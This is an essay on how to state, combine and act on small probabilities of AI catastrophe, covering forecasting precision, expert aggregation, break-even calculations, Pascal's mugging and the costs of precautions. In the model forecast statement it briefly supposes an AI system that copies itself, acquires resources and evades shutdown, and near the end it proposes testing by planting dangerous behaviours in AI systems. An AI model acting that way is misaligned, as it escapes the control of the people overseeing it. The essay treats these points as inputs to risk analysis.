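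Vague wording can do damage. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) recall in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* that in 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean that the odds were good.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to explain how they reached their figures, and Karger accepts that policymakers will struggle to rely on a "black box number". It is better to give both a number and the reasons for it. Nobody has earned enough trust on this subject to give a number alone, and without a number readers can't tell whether the forecaster means 5% or 0.001%.

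### How much precision the evidence supports

Friedman and colleagues tested whether exact percentages carry more information than rough ones. They took 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 questions about world politics between 2011 and 2015, rounded each to the middle of a wider band, as if the forecaster had chosen a phrase such as "unlikely", and recalculated the Brier scores. If the exact figures had been false precision, rounding would not have made the scores worse.

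| Bands | Average loss of accuracy, all forecasters | Average loss, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 7 equal bands | 1.9% | 40% |
| 3 equal bands | 12% | 236% |
| 2 equal bands | 31% | 562% |

A few questions inflate the averages for superforecasters, but their median loss with seven bands was still 10%.

The value of precision in small probabilities depended on the forecaster. Rounding to seven bands turned every forecast from 0 to 14% into about 7%, which made superforecasters' Brier scores on those forecasts 86% worse on average. For forecasters as a whole, rounding made the average Brier score slightly worse but the median slightly better, and it improved both the average and median log scores. Many ordinary forecasters' small probabilities were evidently too extreme. Friedman nevertheless concluded from an early version of the study, in the Early Warning Project's *When It Comes to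 Forecasting, Put a Number On It*, that forecasters could reliably tell a 5% chance from a 2% one.

The study can't show whether anyone can tell 1% from 0.1%. Participants answered in whole percentages, so they couldn't state 0.1%. When the researchers calculated log scores, they replaced every forecast of 0% with 1%, so forecasts of 0% and 1% received the same score. The forecasts also extended only 76 days ahead on average. The average superforecaster could reliably sort forecasts into only about 11 equal bands, each about nine percentage points wide. The lowest band therefore includes both 1% and 0.001%, which differ by a factor of a thousand.

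Below 1%, it makes more sense to use a scale with steps of a factor of ten, such as 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. In the experiment on causes of death, people's extreme odds differed far more than their error rates did, so even these steps may be finer than intuition can distinguish. A forecaster who has no count, physical law or tested model to separate 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000 should give a range that includes both.

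The tournament's 0.38% is the median answer of 88 superforecasters, but it is too exact as an estimate of the risk. "Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100" would be a better summary, though even that range leaves out many of their answers. A quarter gave 1% or more, and another quarter gave figures so low that Narayanan and Kapoor could not distinguish them from zero on the published graph.

### Combining estimates that are far apart

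Suppose five experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 20%. Their mean is 5.2% and their median is 1%. Their geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the five numbers multiplied together, is 0.63%. A journalist could honestly report either the mean or the geometric mean, although the mean is about eight times larger. The table shows how much each of the three averages changes when one expert changes their estimate.

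| Change | Mean | Median | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 1% | 0.63% |
| Highest estimate rises from 20% to 90% | 19% | 1% | 0.85% |
| Middle estimate rises from 1% to 3% | 5.6% | 3% | 0.79% |
| Lowest estimate falls from 0.01% to 1 in a billion | 5.2% | 1% | 0.063% |

The best argument for using the mean comes from probability theory. If one of five experts is right and each is equally likely to be that one, an expert who puts the risk at 20% adds four percentage points to the combined estimate, however confident the others are. But one very alarmed expert can largely determine the mean, with or without good reasons. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the mean was more than three times the median.

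The median is much harder for one person to distort, and it did well on the 2022 tournament's short-term questions. But it can be unstable when a group is split in two. If the 11 sceptics in the 2023 project had all said 0.1% and the 11 worried participants had all said 25%, the median would have been about 12.5%, which none of them believed. One more sceptic would have moved it to 0.1%, and one more worried participant would have moved it to 25%.

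The geometric mean suits experts who are all making rough guesses at the same quantity and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. Forecasting tournaments give some support to a similar method, which averages the logarithms of the experts' odds. An event's odds are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen. *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic, 2017) lists weighted averages of log-odds as one way to get accurate forecasts from a crowd. Averaging the five experts' log-odds with equal weights gives a probability of 0.66%.

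However, the geometric mean is very sensitive to tiny estimates. A single estimate of one in a billion can cut the result tenfold, and a single estimate of zero makes it zero. An expert with no evidence could therefore make the combined estimate of a serious risk negligible by claiming to be certain or nearly certain that it won't happen.

Friedman and colleagues explain that the team that won the American intelligence agencies' tournament gave more weight to people with good records and then "extremized" the combined forecast, moving it further from 50%. This can help when each person knows only part of the evidence. But extremizing the five experts' 0.66% by multiplying its log-odds by 1.5 would lower it to 0.055%. The tournament left out most questions about very unlikely events, so the team's success doesn't justify making an extinction estimate twelve times smaller.

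A single forecaster also has to choose between the mean and the median. Someone who thinks the risk could be anything from 0.01% to 20% will get the best expected score by stating the mean of those possibilities. But as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, a person's "true belief," as we usually use the term, may be closer to the median. Forecasters should say which one they are giving.

No single way to summarise experts' estimates is best for every purpose, so survey organisers should publish all the answers, or at least the quartiles. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI at 0.25% or less, and a quarter put it at 12% or more. Readers learn much more from those figures than from the median of 3%. If a reader needs one number, the mean makes sense when any of the experts might have the right view of the world, and the geometric mean makes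 sense when they all share one view but guess imprecisely. The median is safer if some of the answers may be careless.

### A model statement

A fairly sceptical forecaster could apply this advice as follows. The figures are invented, and a more worried forecaster could use the same form with higher figures.

> The chance that AI causes human extinction by the end of 2100, leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive, is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. My average estimate is about 0.3%, or 3 in 1,000. I assume that companies and governments will take about as much care as they do now. My model of how this could happen gives 0.1%. I think there is a 20% chance that the model is seriously wrong, and in that case the risk is about 1%, though it could be anywhere from 0.1% to 5%. There is a 10% chance that by the end of 2030 independent evaluators will find an AI system that can copy itself, acquire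 resources and evade shutdown. If they do, I will raise my estimate to about 1%. If they don't, I will lower it to about 0.2%.

The forecaster names the event and the date because changing either can greatly change the probability, as the tournament's figures for 2030 and 2100 show. Mentioning only extinction also avoids the confusion over "disempowerment".

Stating the assumed level of care addresses a problem that a reader raised in response to Narayanan and Kapoor. Astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids without assuming that anyone will try to deflect one. AI risk has no such baseline, because AI exists only if people build it, and companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making them useful. A forecaster may give a low figure because they expect strong precautions, so citing that figure as proof that the precautions are unnecessary would be a mistake. The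 forecaster could also give separate estimates for slow and rapid progress, since the median expert on the 2026 panel gave figures for the two that differed by a factor of five.

The single figure comes from the formula for argument failure:

80% × 0.1% + 20% × 1% = 0.28%

The range comes from replacing the 1% with 0.1%, which gives a total of 0.1%, and with 5%, which gives 1.08%. It shows how far the answer moves when the forecaster changes the least certain assumption, and is not a statistical confidence interval. The forecaster writes the result both as a percentage and as "3 in 1,000" because the public's answers differed so widely between the percentage survey and the "1 in X" survey.

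About 70% of the total comes from the chance that the model is wrong, much as reactor accidents often came from causes that analysts had left out. Narayanan and Kapoor object that no model can calculate the chance of its own failure, and the 20% chance of failure used here is indeed a judgment. Stating it separately lets readers substitute their own estimate. Someone who thinks the model has a 50% chance of being wrong would get a total of 0.55%.

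The promise to change the estimate follows the sceptics in the 2023 project. They told the organisers that a finding like this from an independent evaluator such as METR would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%. They gave it only about a 1% chance of happening, so to be consistent they should have lowered their estimate to about 0.09% if it did not. The forecaster's figures pass the same test:

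10% × 1% + 90% × 0.2% = 0.28%

A forecaster who named only results that would raise the estimate, and planned to leave it unchanged otherwise, would fail this test. The estimate should already include the chance of bad news, so it should fall if none arrives. Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction after the event, but at the end of 2030 anyone will be able to check whether evaluators reported such a system and whether the forecaster changed the estimate as promised.

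## How to use a small probability of AI catastrophe in decisions

A government considering a precaution against AI catastrophe only needs to know whether the chance of catastrophe is above the break-even probability, the level at which the precaution is worth its cost.

Suppose a programme for testing advanced AI systems costs $1 billion and would halve the chance that AI kills all 8 billion people alive today. If the government values each life at $1 million, the loss would be $8 quadrillion. Call the loss *L*, the cost of the programme *C*, the chance of the catastrophe *p*, and the share of that chance that the programme removes *r*. The programme is worth paying for if

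*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

so the break-even probability is

*C* / (*r* × *L*) = $1 billion / (0.5 × $8 quadrillion) = 2.5 in 10 million

or 1 in 4 million. At a risk of 0.01% the expected benefit is $400 billion, and at 1% it is $40 trillion. Two forecasters who give those figures disagree by a factor of 100, but both should support the programme.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's "1 in X" survey, the public's median estimate of the probability of extinction caused by AI was 1 in 30 million. At that probability, the expected benefit is only about $133 million, and the government should not spend the money. In the institute's percentage survey, the median was 2%, or 80,000 times the break-even probability. The way a survey asks the question could therefore reverse the decision.

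The example leaves out future generations, and counting them would lower the break-even probability. But it also assumes a single payment. If the programme costs $1 billion a year for 75 years, the break-even probability rises to about 1 in 53,000.

The most generous assumption is that $1 billion would halve the risk. The table shows what happens if the programme does less.

| Share of the risk removed | Break-even | Worth it at 1 in 30 million? | At 0.01%? | At 1%? |
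|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 4 million | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1% | 1 in 80,000 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 0.1% | 1 in 8,000 | No | No | Yes |
| 0.001% | 1 in 80 | No | No | No |

An error in *r* matters as much as an error of the same proportion in *p*, but the published forecasts of AI risk estimate only *p*. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill estimate the product of the two. They suggest that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. That would be at least 80 times the break-even value of *p* × *r*, which is 1 in 8 million. But their figure is also a judgment. For it to be right, the money would have to remove 0.1% of the risk if the risk is 1%, or 10% of the risk if the risk is 0.01%.

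### "Big bang, low bar"

The formula implies that the break-even probability falls as the possible loss grows. Price's slogan for this is "big bang, low bar". The more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He was responding to a 2023 Nature editorial that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday and deal with the harms AI was already causing. Price sees no reason to choose between addressing future catastrophe and present harms.

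Price, drawing on the philosopher Heather Douglas, uses the principle to decide who bears the burden of proof. An emergency room treats many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending home someone who is having one would be much worse. A criminal court lets some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is worse. Price argues that wrongly dismissing an AI catastrophe would do so much harm that people who want to set the risk aside need a far stronger case than people who want to take it seriously.

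His cautionary example is the night before the Space Shuttle Challenger's last launch. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the booster seals, warned that freezing weather made it too dangerous to fly, and their managers at first recommended a delay. A NASA manager asked, "When do you want me to launch – next April?" Thiokol's managers then overruled the engineers.

For AI, Price suggests the airlines' rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a "very crude upper bound" on acceptable risk. This bound is hard to apply because it is a rate per flight, while most AI forecasts cover decades. It also leaves out the cost of precautions. Slowing AI development might cost $10 trillion, somewhat less than a tenth of the world's annual output. Even if that halved the risk, the break-even probability would be 0.25%, which is 10,000 times higher than for the testing programme.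 A risk that justifies research and testing may therefore not justify every proposed precaution.

One objection to Price's principle is that it would forbid everything, since anyone could block a project by claiming it has a tiny chance of ending the world. Price considers this reasonable and says any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern. He adds that the objection isn't really relevant to AI, where the claimed probabilities are "very far from tiny". That is a good answer for people who accept those probabilities, but not for critics such as Narayanan and Kapoor, who think forecasters can't justify them.

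### Thorstad's objection to unsupported probabilities

In *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), David Thorstad rejects an argument he calls the "nontrivial probability gambit". A critic says that a claim about the future is implausible and lacks evidence. The defender replies, without offering new evidence, that the claim surely has a 1% chance of being true, and that 1% is enough when so much is at stake.

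Thorstad's main target is longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be one of our main priorities. Many arguments for it depend on the "time of perils" hypothesis, the idea that the risk of extinction is very high now but will soon fall and stay low. In the versions he criticises, the risk is 10–20% this century, drops by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and stays low for a million years or longer. Without that drop, preventing extinction now would achieve much less, because at a constant risk of 20% per century humanity could expect to last only about five centuries.

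Thorstad objects that anyone can invent a scenario with enormous stakes. His example is a "time of carols", when all future people are held captive and made to hear Christmas songs forever. Nobody would give this a 1% chance just because it would be terrible, and Thorstad would put it below 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. People could invent thousands of incompatible scenarios like this, and because their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%, most must be far below 1%. Thorstad concludes that a strong claim about the future should get a trivial probability until someone gives a substantial argument for a higher one.

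Repeating the gambit also reduces the expected benefit very quickly. In one estimate, Greaves and MacAskill put the number of future people at 10²⁴. If an argument for protecting them needs twelve claims to be true, and each has a 1% chance of being true if the earlier ones are true, the chance that all twelve are true is 1 in 10²⁴. This reduces the expected benefit from 10²⁴ lives to one.

The objection applies to the testing programme too. Thorstad also doubts that anyone has shown either that AI is a significant near-term threat to humanity's survival or that people can do much to reduce the threat. Suppose an advocate says there is surely a 1% chance of catastrophe and that the programme would surely remove 1% of it. The programme then passes the test by a factor of 800, even though the advocate has given no evidence for either number. The same two claims would justify spending $1 billion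 on each of 10,000 other imagined disasters, or $10 trillion in all.

This is a strong argument against inventing a 1% figure, but it doesn't show that the right figure for AI is close to zero, because an AI catastrophe could happen in many ways, unlike the time of carols. David Mathers, a commenter on the essay, defends the time of perils similarly. Extinction risk could rise and then fall along many paths, and people would have an obvious motive to make it fall, whereas nobody has a comparable motive to bring about the time of carols.

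### Chappell's reply and the burden of proof

One of the arguments that Thorstad gives as an example of the gambit comes from the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell. Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, argues that we can't show that the expected loss is small just by showing that a reassuring model is probably right. Suppose a government is 99% confident in a model that puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1 in 30 million, and gives 1% to a model that puts it at 5%. The combined risk is

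99% × 1 in 30 million + 1% × 5% ≈ 0.05%

which is 2,000 times the break-even for the testing programme. Almost all of it comes from the model that the government thinks is probably wrong, as in Ord and colleagues' formula for flawed arguments. To reject the programme, the government would have to give the worrying model a chance below about 1 in 230,000.

Chappell allows that equally large stakes on the other side could cancel the danger. A commenter, TFD, thinks this exception weakens the argument more than Chappell admits, because many moderate losses could also outweigh one large but unlikely gain. TFD argues that we have to add up all the important possibilities to know the expected value, rather than stop at one alarming model. That seems right, so the downsides of a precaution need as much attention as the catastrophe.

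Another reader of *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* argued that Chappell's side also relies on extreme probabilities. To think that humanity might last for millions of centuries, someone has to believe that the risk of extinction in most of those centuries will be minute. The reader later withdrew the objection after working out that the risk could fall quite slowly. If it is 1/*N* in the *N*th century, starting with the second, the chance of surviving through century *N* is

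1/2 × 2/3 × … × (*N* − 1)/*N* = 1/*N*

The expected number of centuries is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, a sum that grows without limit. So believing in a long future doesn't require wild overconfidence about any one century. The calculation is not evidence that the risk will fall in this way.

Chappell and Thorstad each say the other has missed the point. Chappell objects that an earlier paper by Thorstad treated the time of perils hypothesis being "probably false" as enough to undermine the case for reducing extinction risk. Chappell says the probability would have to be negligible. Thorstad replies that academic readers already understand this, and that he called the arguments "inconclusive" so that readers could choose their own probabilities. Chappell says he used 1% to illustrate how expected value works, not to persuade anyone who thinks the true figure is negligible.

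Thorstad and Chappell also disagree about who has to supply the evidence. Thorstad thinks it is the person who gives an implausible claim more than a trivial probability. Chappell answers that reasonable people differ about which claims are implausible, so Thorstad can't treat his own starting point as the default. Chappell thinks anyone who wants to change another person's mind has to offer a reason, whichever side they are on.

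Much of this dispute, including Price's part in it, is easier to resolve if we separate how likely a catastrophe is from how likely it has to be before we act. A doctor can admit a patient with a 2% chance of a heart attack without believing the chance is higher. The break-even probability already accounts for the consequences of a mistake, so also raising the risk estimate because the stakes are high would count the stakes twice. Price's asymmetry should therefore affect the decision, and Thorstad's demand for evidence should affect the estimate, even when the estimate is low. Anyone who rejects the testing programme because the risk is too small has to defend a figure below 1 in 4 million, and people who state odds that long from intuition are often wrong.

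In *X-risk agnosticism*, Chappell suggests that someone with no firm view could choose a probability by dividing their confidence among several approaches, such as relying on humanity's record of survival, deferring to experts or judging the arguments directly. Some of these approaches give alarmingly high probabilities, and anyone who can't confidently reject them has to give them some weight. Chappell considers anything from about 0.1% to 5% reasonable for a global existential catastrophe this century, though he admits that these are "basically made-up numbers". Thorstad could fairly reply that dividing confidence in this way provides no evidence for any of the approaches.

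Chappell thinks society should spend something on these dangers unless it can put their probability at around one in a million or lower. That threshold is only four times the break-even probability for the testing programme. He rejects spending 99.9% of the world's resources on them, but considers even 0.001%, about $1 billion a year, too little.

### Pascal's mugging and probability thresholds

If the possible gain is large enough, the break-even probability becomes extremely small. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who offers Blaise Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life, delivered by magic, in exchange for his wallet. The mugger calculates that the deal is worth nearly 100 units of happiness to Pascal on average, and Pascal hands over the wallet. If a happy day is worth one unit, Pascal must think there is about a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger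 will deliver. If he had put the chance a thousand times lower, the mugger could have promised a thousand times as many days.

In philosophy, "fanaticism" is the view that a tiny chance of a good enough outcome is always better than a sure but smaller gain. Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* uses a story to show why this view is hard to avoid. The devil visits someone with a year to live and offers ten years instead, with a 99.9% chance of success and immediate death otherwise. Each later offer multiplies the years by ten and the chance of success by 0.999. After ten trades, the person has a 99% chance of ten billion years. After 50,000 trades, the chance of surviving is less than 1 in 10²¹. To avoid this result, the person has to turn down an offer that seems excellent.

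Some philosophers accept fanaticism, but it has odd consequences. Barrett points out in *In Defence of Moderation* that fanaticism makes any chance of infinite value, however small, better than any certain finite benefit. We can't be completely sure that infinite value is impossible, so we would have to spend all our time looking for slightly better chances of it.

*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) keeps ordinary expected value but argues that Pascal overlooks the chance of an enormous reward for keeping his wallet, perhaps from another mugger he hasn't met. Such possibilities could balance the mugger's offer, but they would have to do so almost exactly, because any small difference between the chances, multiplied by a huge reward, would still determine what he should do. Barrett thinks it would be "suspiciously convenient" if the chances cancelled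 every time.

Another option on Kosonen's list is to put an upper limit on how good any outcome can be. The mugger then can't make up for a lower probability by promising more. But close to the limit, saving billions more people would add almost no value.

Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested the same in 1714. Thorstad lists some possible thresholds: about 1 in 100,000 from the Marquis de Condorcet, 1 in a million from the mathematician Émile Borel, and 1 in 2 quadrillion from Monton. Monton's is just high enough for the probability in Bostrom's mugger example to count as zero. Under Condorcet's and Borel's, the public's estimate of a 1 in 30 million chance of extinction caused by AI would also count as zero. A risk of 0.01% is above all three thresholds.

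The main problem with a threshold is that the answer depends on how people divide up the possibilities, as Barrington explains in *Deontological decision theory* (2022). Suppose an AI catastrophe has a 1% chance, split evenly among 100,000 scenarios. Each scenario has a chance of 1 in 10 million, so someone who applied Borel's threshold to each one would ignore the whole 1%. Barrington adds that a threshold makes people indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one when both are below it.

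Ignoring probabilities below a threshold also causes trouble when risks are repeated. Driving 500 miles carries roughly a one-in-a-million chance of death. With a threshold of 1 in 100 million, a driver could ignore the danger of each mile and never wear a seatbelt, although the lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* defends thresholds by letting the driver add up the risk over many trips and choose one policy for all of them. But the driver must then decide how much to add together before applying the threshold. If we combine every possible outcome first, nothing is small enough to ignore. The essay suggests combining only outcomes of similar value, but concedes that this fails if there are two million equally likely outcomes, each worth 100 times as much as the one before.

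Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* gives a different reason for ignoring tiny probabilities, which is that our evidence is often too coarse to distinguish them from zero. This justifies ignoring the mugger, since nobody can have evidence for a figure like 1 in 10 quadrillion. Rounding down is riskier for AI, because if the evidence can't distinguish 1 in 1,000 from zero, we would ignore a risk thousands of times higher than the break-even probability for the testing programme.

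For most estimates of AI risk, none of this affects whether to fund the programme. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* makes the same point about Greaves and MacAskill's figure of 1 in 100,000 per $1 billion, which seems too high for any sensible threshold to exclude. The puzzle matters much more when an advocate relies on 10²⁴ future lives to justify a project with a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of helping. That project saves 10,000 lives in expectation. The essay's approach would be to treat the chance as zero and spend the money on people alive today.

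### Costs on the other side

Almost all precautions against unlikely disasters turn out to have been unnecessary. If the risk is 0.01%, 9,999 times out of 10,000 no catastrophe would have happened even without a testing programme. A false alarm is therefore weak evidence that the decision was wrong, just as a house that never burns down is weak evidence against buying insurance. But false alarms still cost money, and people may stop listening to warnings after several false alarms.

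Money spent on one danger is also not available for anything else. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* assumes that charities can save a life for about $4,000 by handing out bed nets against malaria. If they could keep doing so at that price, $1 billion would save 250,000 lives. The testing programme would have to save more than that on average, so with half the risk removed the break-even rises from 1 in 4 million to

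250,000 / (0.5 × 8 billion) = 1 in 16,000

A risk of 0.01% is still just high enough for the programme to break even. If the programme removes 1% of the risk, the break-even risk is about 0.31%, slightly below superforecasters' median estimate of 0.38% for extinction by 2100.

Delay can be even more harmful. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a precaution that postponed it by one year would lead to 6 million deaths. If the precaution also halved the risk of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people, that risk would have to be above 0.15% for the precaution to save more lives than it lost. This figure depends on a guess about how much good AI will do, which is as uncertain as the forecasts of harm.

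In *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, Barnett expects society to regulate AI too heavily because he thinks it has generally done so with other technologies. If he is right, a campaigner who gets one more rule passed may make things worse, even if the risk is real. This is a reason to look closely at what an additional rule would achieve. But a general tendency to overregulate is weak evidence of whether a particular rule is worth having, and Barnett himself calls his view a "personal bias".

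A precaution can also create danger. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne raise the possibility in *AI Safety* that efforts to make AI safe could lead to a worse disaster. For example, fixing small failures might encourage companies to build and rely on more powerful systems, so that the failure they eventually miss does more harm. Slowing AI down could also increase the danger if less careful developers take the lead. And it would prolong our exposure to other dangers that AI might help to control. Chappell considers it plausible that well-aligned AI would greatly improve humanity's defences.

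If the precaution adds a risk *q* of an equally large catastrophe, the break-even becomes

*C* / (*r* × *L*) + *q* / *r*

If the testing programme itself added a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe, the break-even probability would rise from 0.25 in a million to 2.25 in a million. An added risk of 0.01% would raise it to about 0.02%, and a government that put the original risk at 0.01% should then reject the programme almost regardless of its price. "Big bang, low bar" therefore also applies to precautions, so a small chance that one will cause a catastrophe deserves as much attention as a small chance that AI will.

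### When a better estimate is worth paying for

A government can use break-even probabilities to decide whether it needs a better forecast at all:

1. Describe the precaution and estimate its cost, including any benefits it would delay and any risks it would add.
2. Estimate the lowest and highest share of the risk that it might remove, and calculate the break-even for each.
3. Compare those break-evens with the full range of plausible estimates of the risk.
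4. If the whole range is above both break-evens, take the precaution, and if it is below both, don't. Otherwise, find out which uncertain number could change the decision and work on that one.

The table applies this to a government that puts the risk between 0.1% and 1%. For simplicity, it leaves out added risks and delayed benefits.

| Precaution | Share of the risk removed | Break-even | Decision |
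|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion testing programme | 1–50% | 1 in 4 million to 1 in 80,000 | Pay for it |
| The same, if the money could buy bed nets | 1–50% | 0.006% to 0.31% | Uncertain |
| $10 trillion slowdown | 10–50% | 0.25% to 1.25% | Uncertain |
| $10 trillion slowdown | At most 5% | At least 2.5% | Reject it |

In the first and last rows, the decision is the same whether the risk is 0.1% or 1%, so further argument over the figure would not change it. In the other two, better information could be very valuable. Suppose the government is confident that the slowdown would halve the risk, but thinks the risk is either 0.1% or 1%, with an average of 0.3%, which implies a 22% chance that it is 1%. If the government has to decide now, it should go ahead with the slowdown, for an expected net benefit of $2 trillion. If a perfect study could first reveal the true risk, the government would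 go ahead only if the risk was 1%, and the expected net benefit would rise to about $6.7 trillion. The study would therefore be worth up to $4.7 trillion, minus any cost of waiting for it.

No real study of extinction risk will be that informative. In the 2023 project that brought worried and sceptical forecasters together, participants expected even their best question to narrow the gap between the two groups by only about one percentage point. It may be easier to study, at least in part, what share of the risk a precaution removes. Evaluators could plant known dangerous behaviours in AI systems and count how many the testing programme catches. If it misses nearly all of them, the case for the programme fails whether the risk is 0.1% or 1%.

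A government that can't get better information in time could take precautions in stages. It could fund the testing programme now and prepare for a slowdown without starting one, then reconsider if the tests find something alarming. This works only if the warning would come early enough to act on, so the government would also have to estimate the chance that it would come too late.
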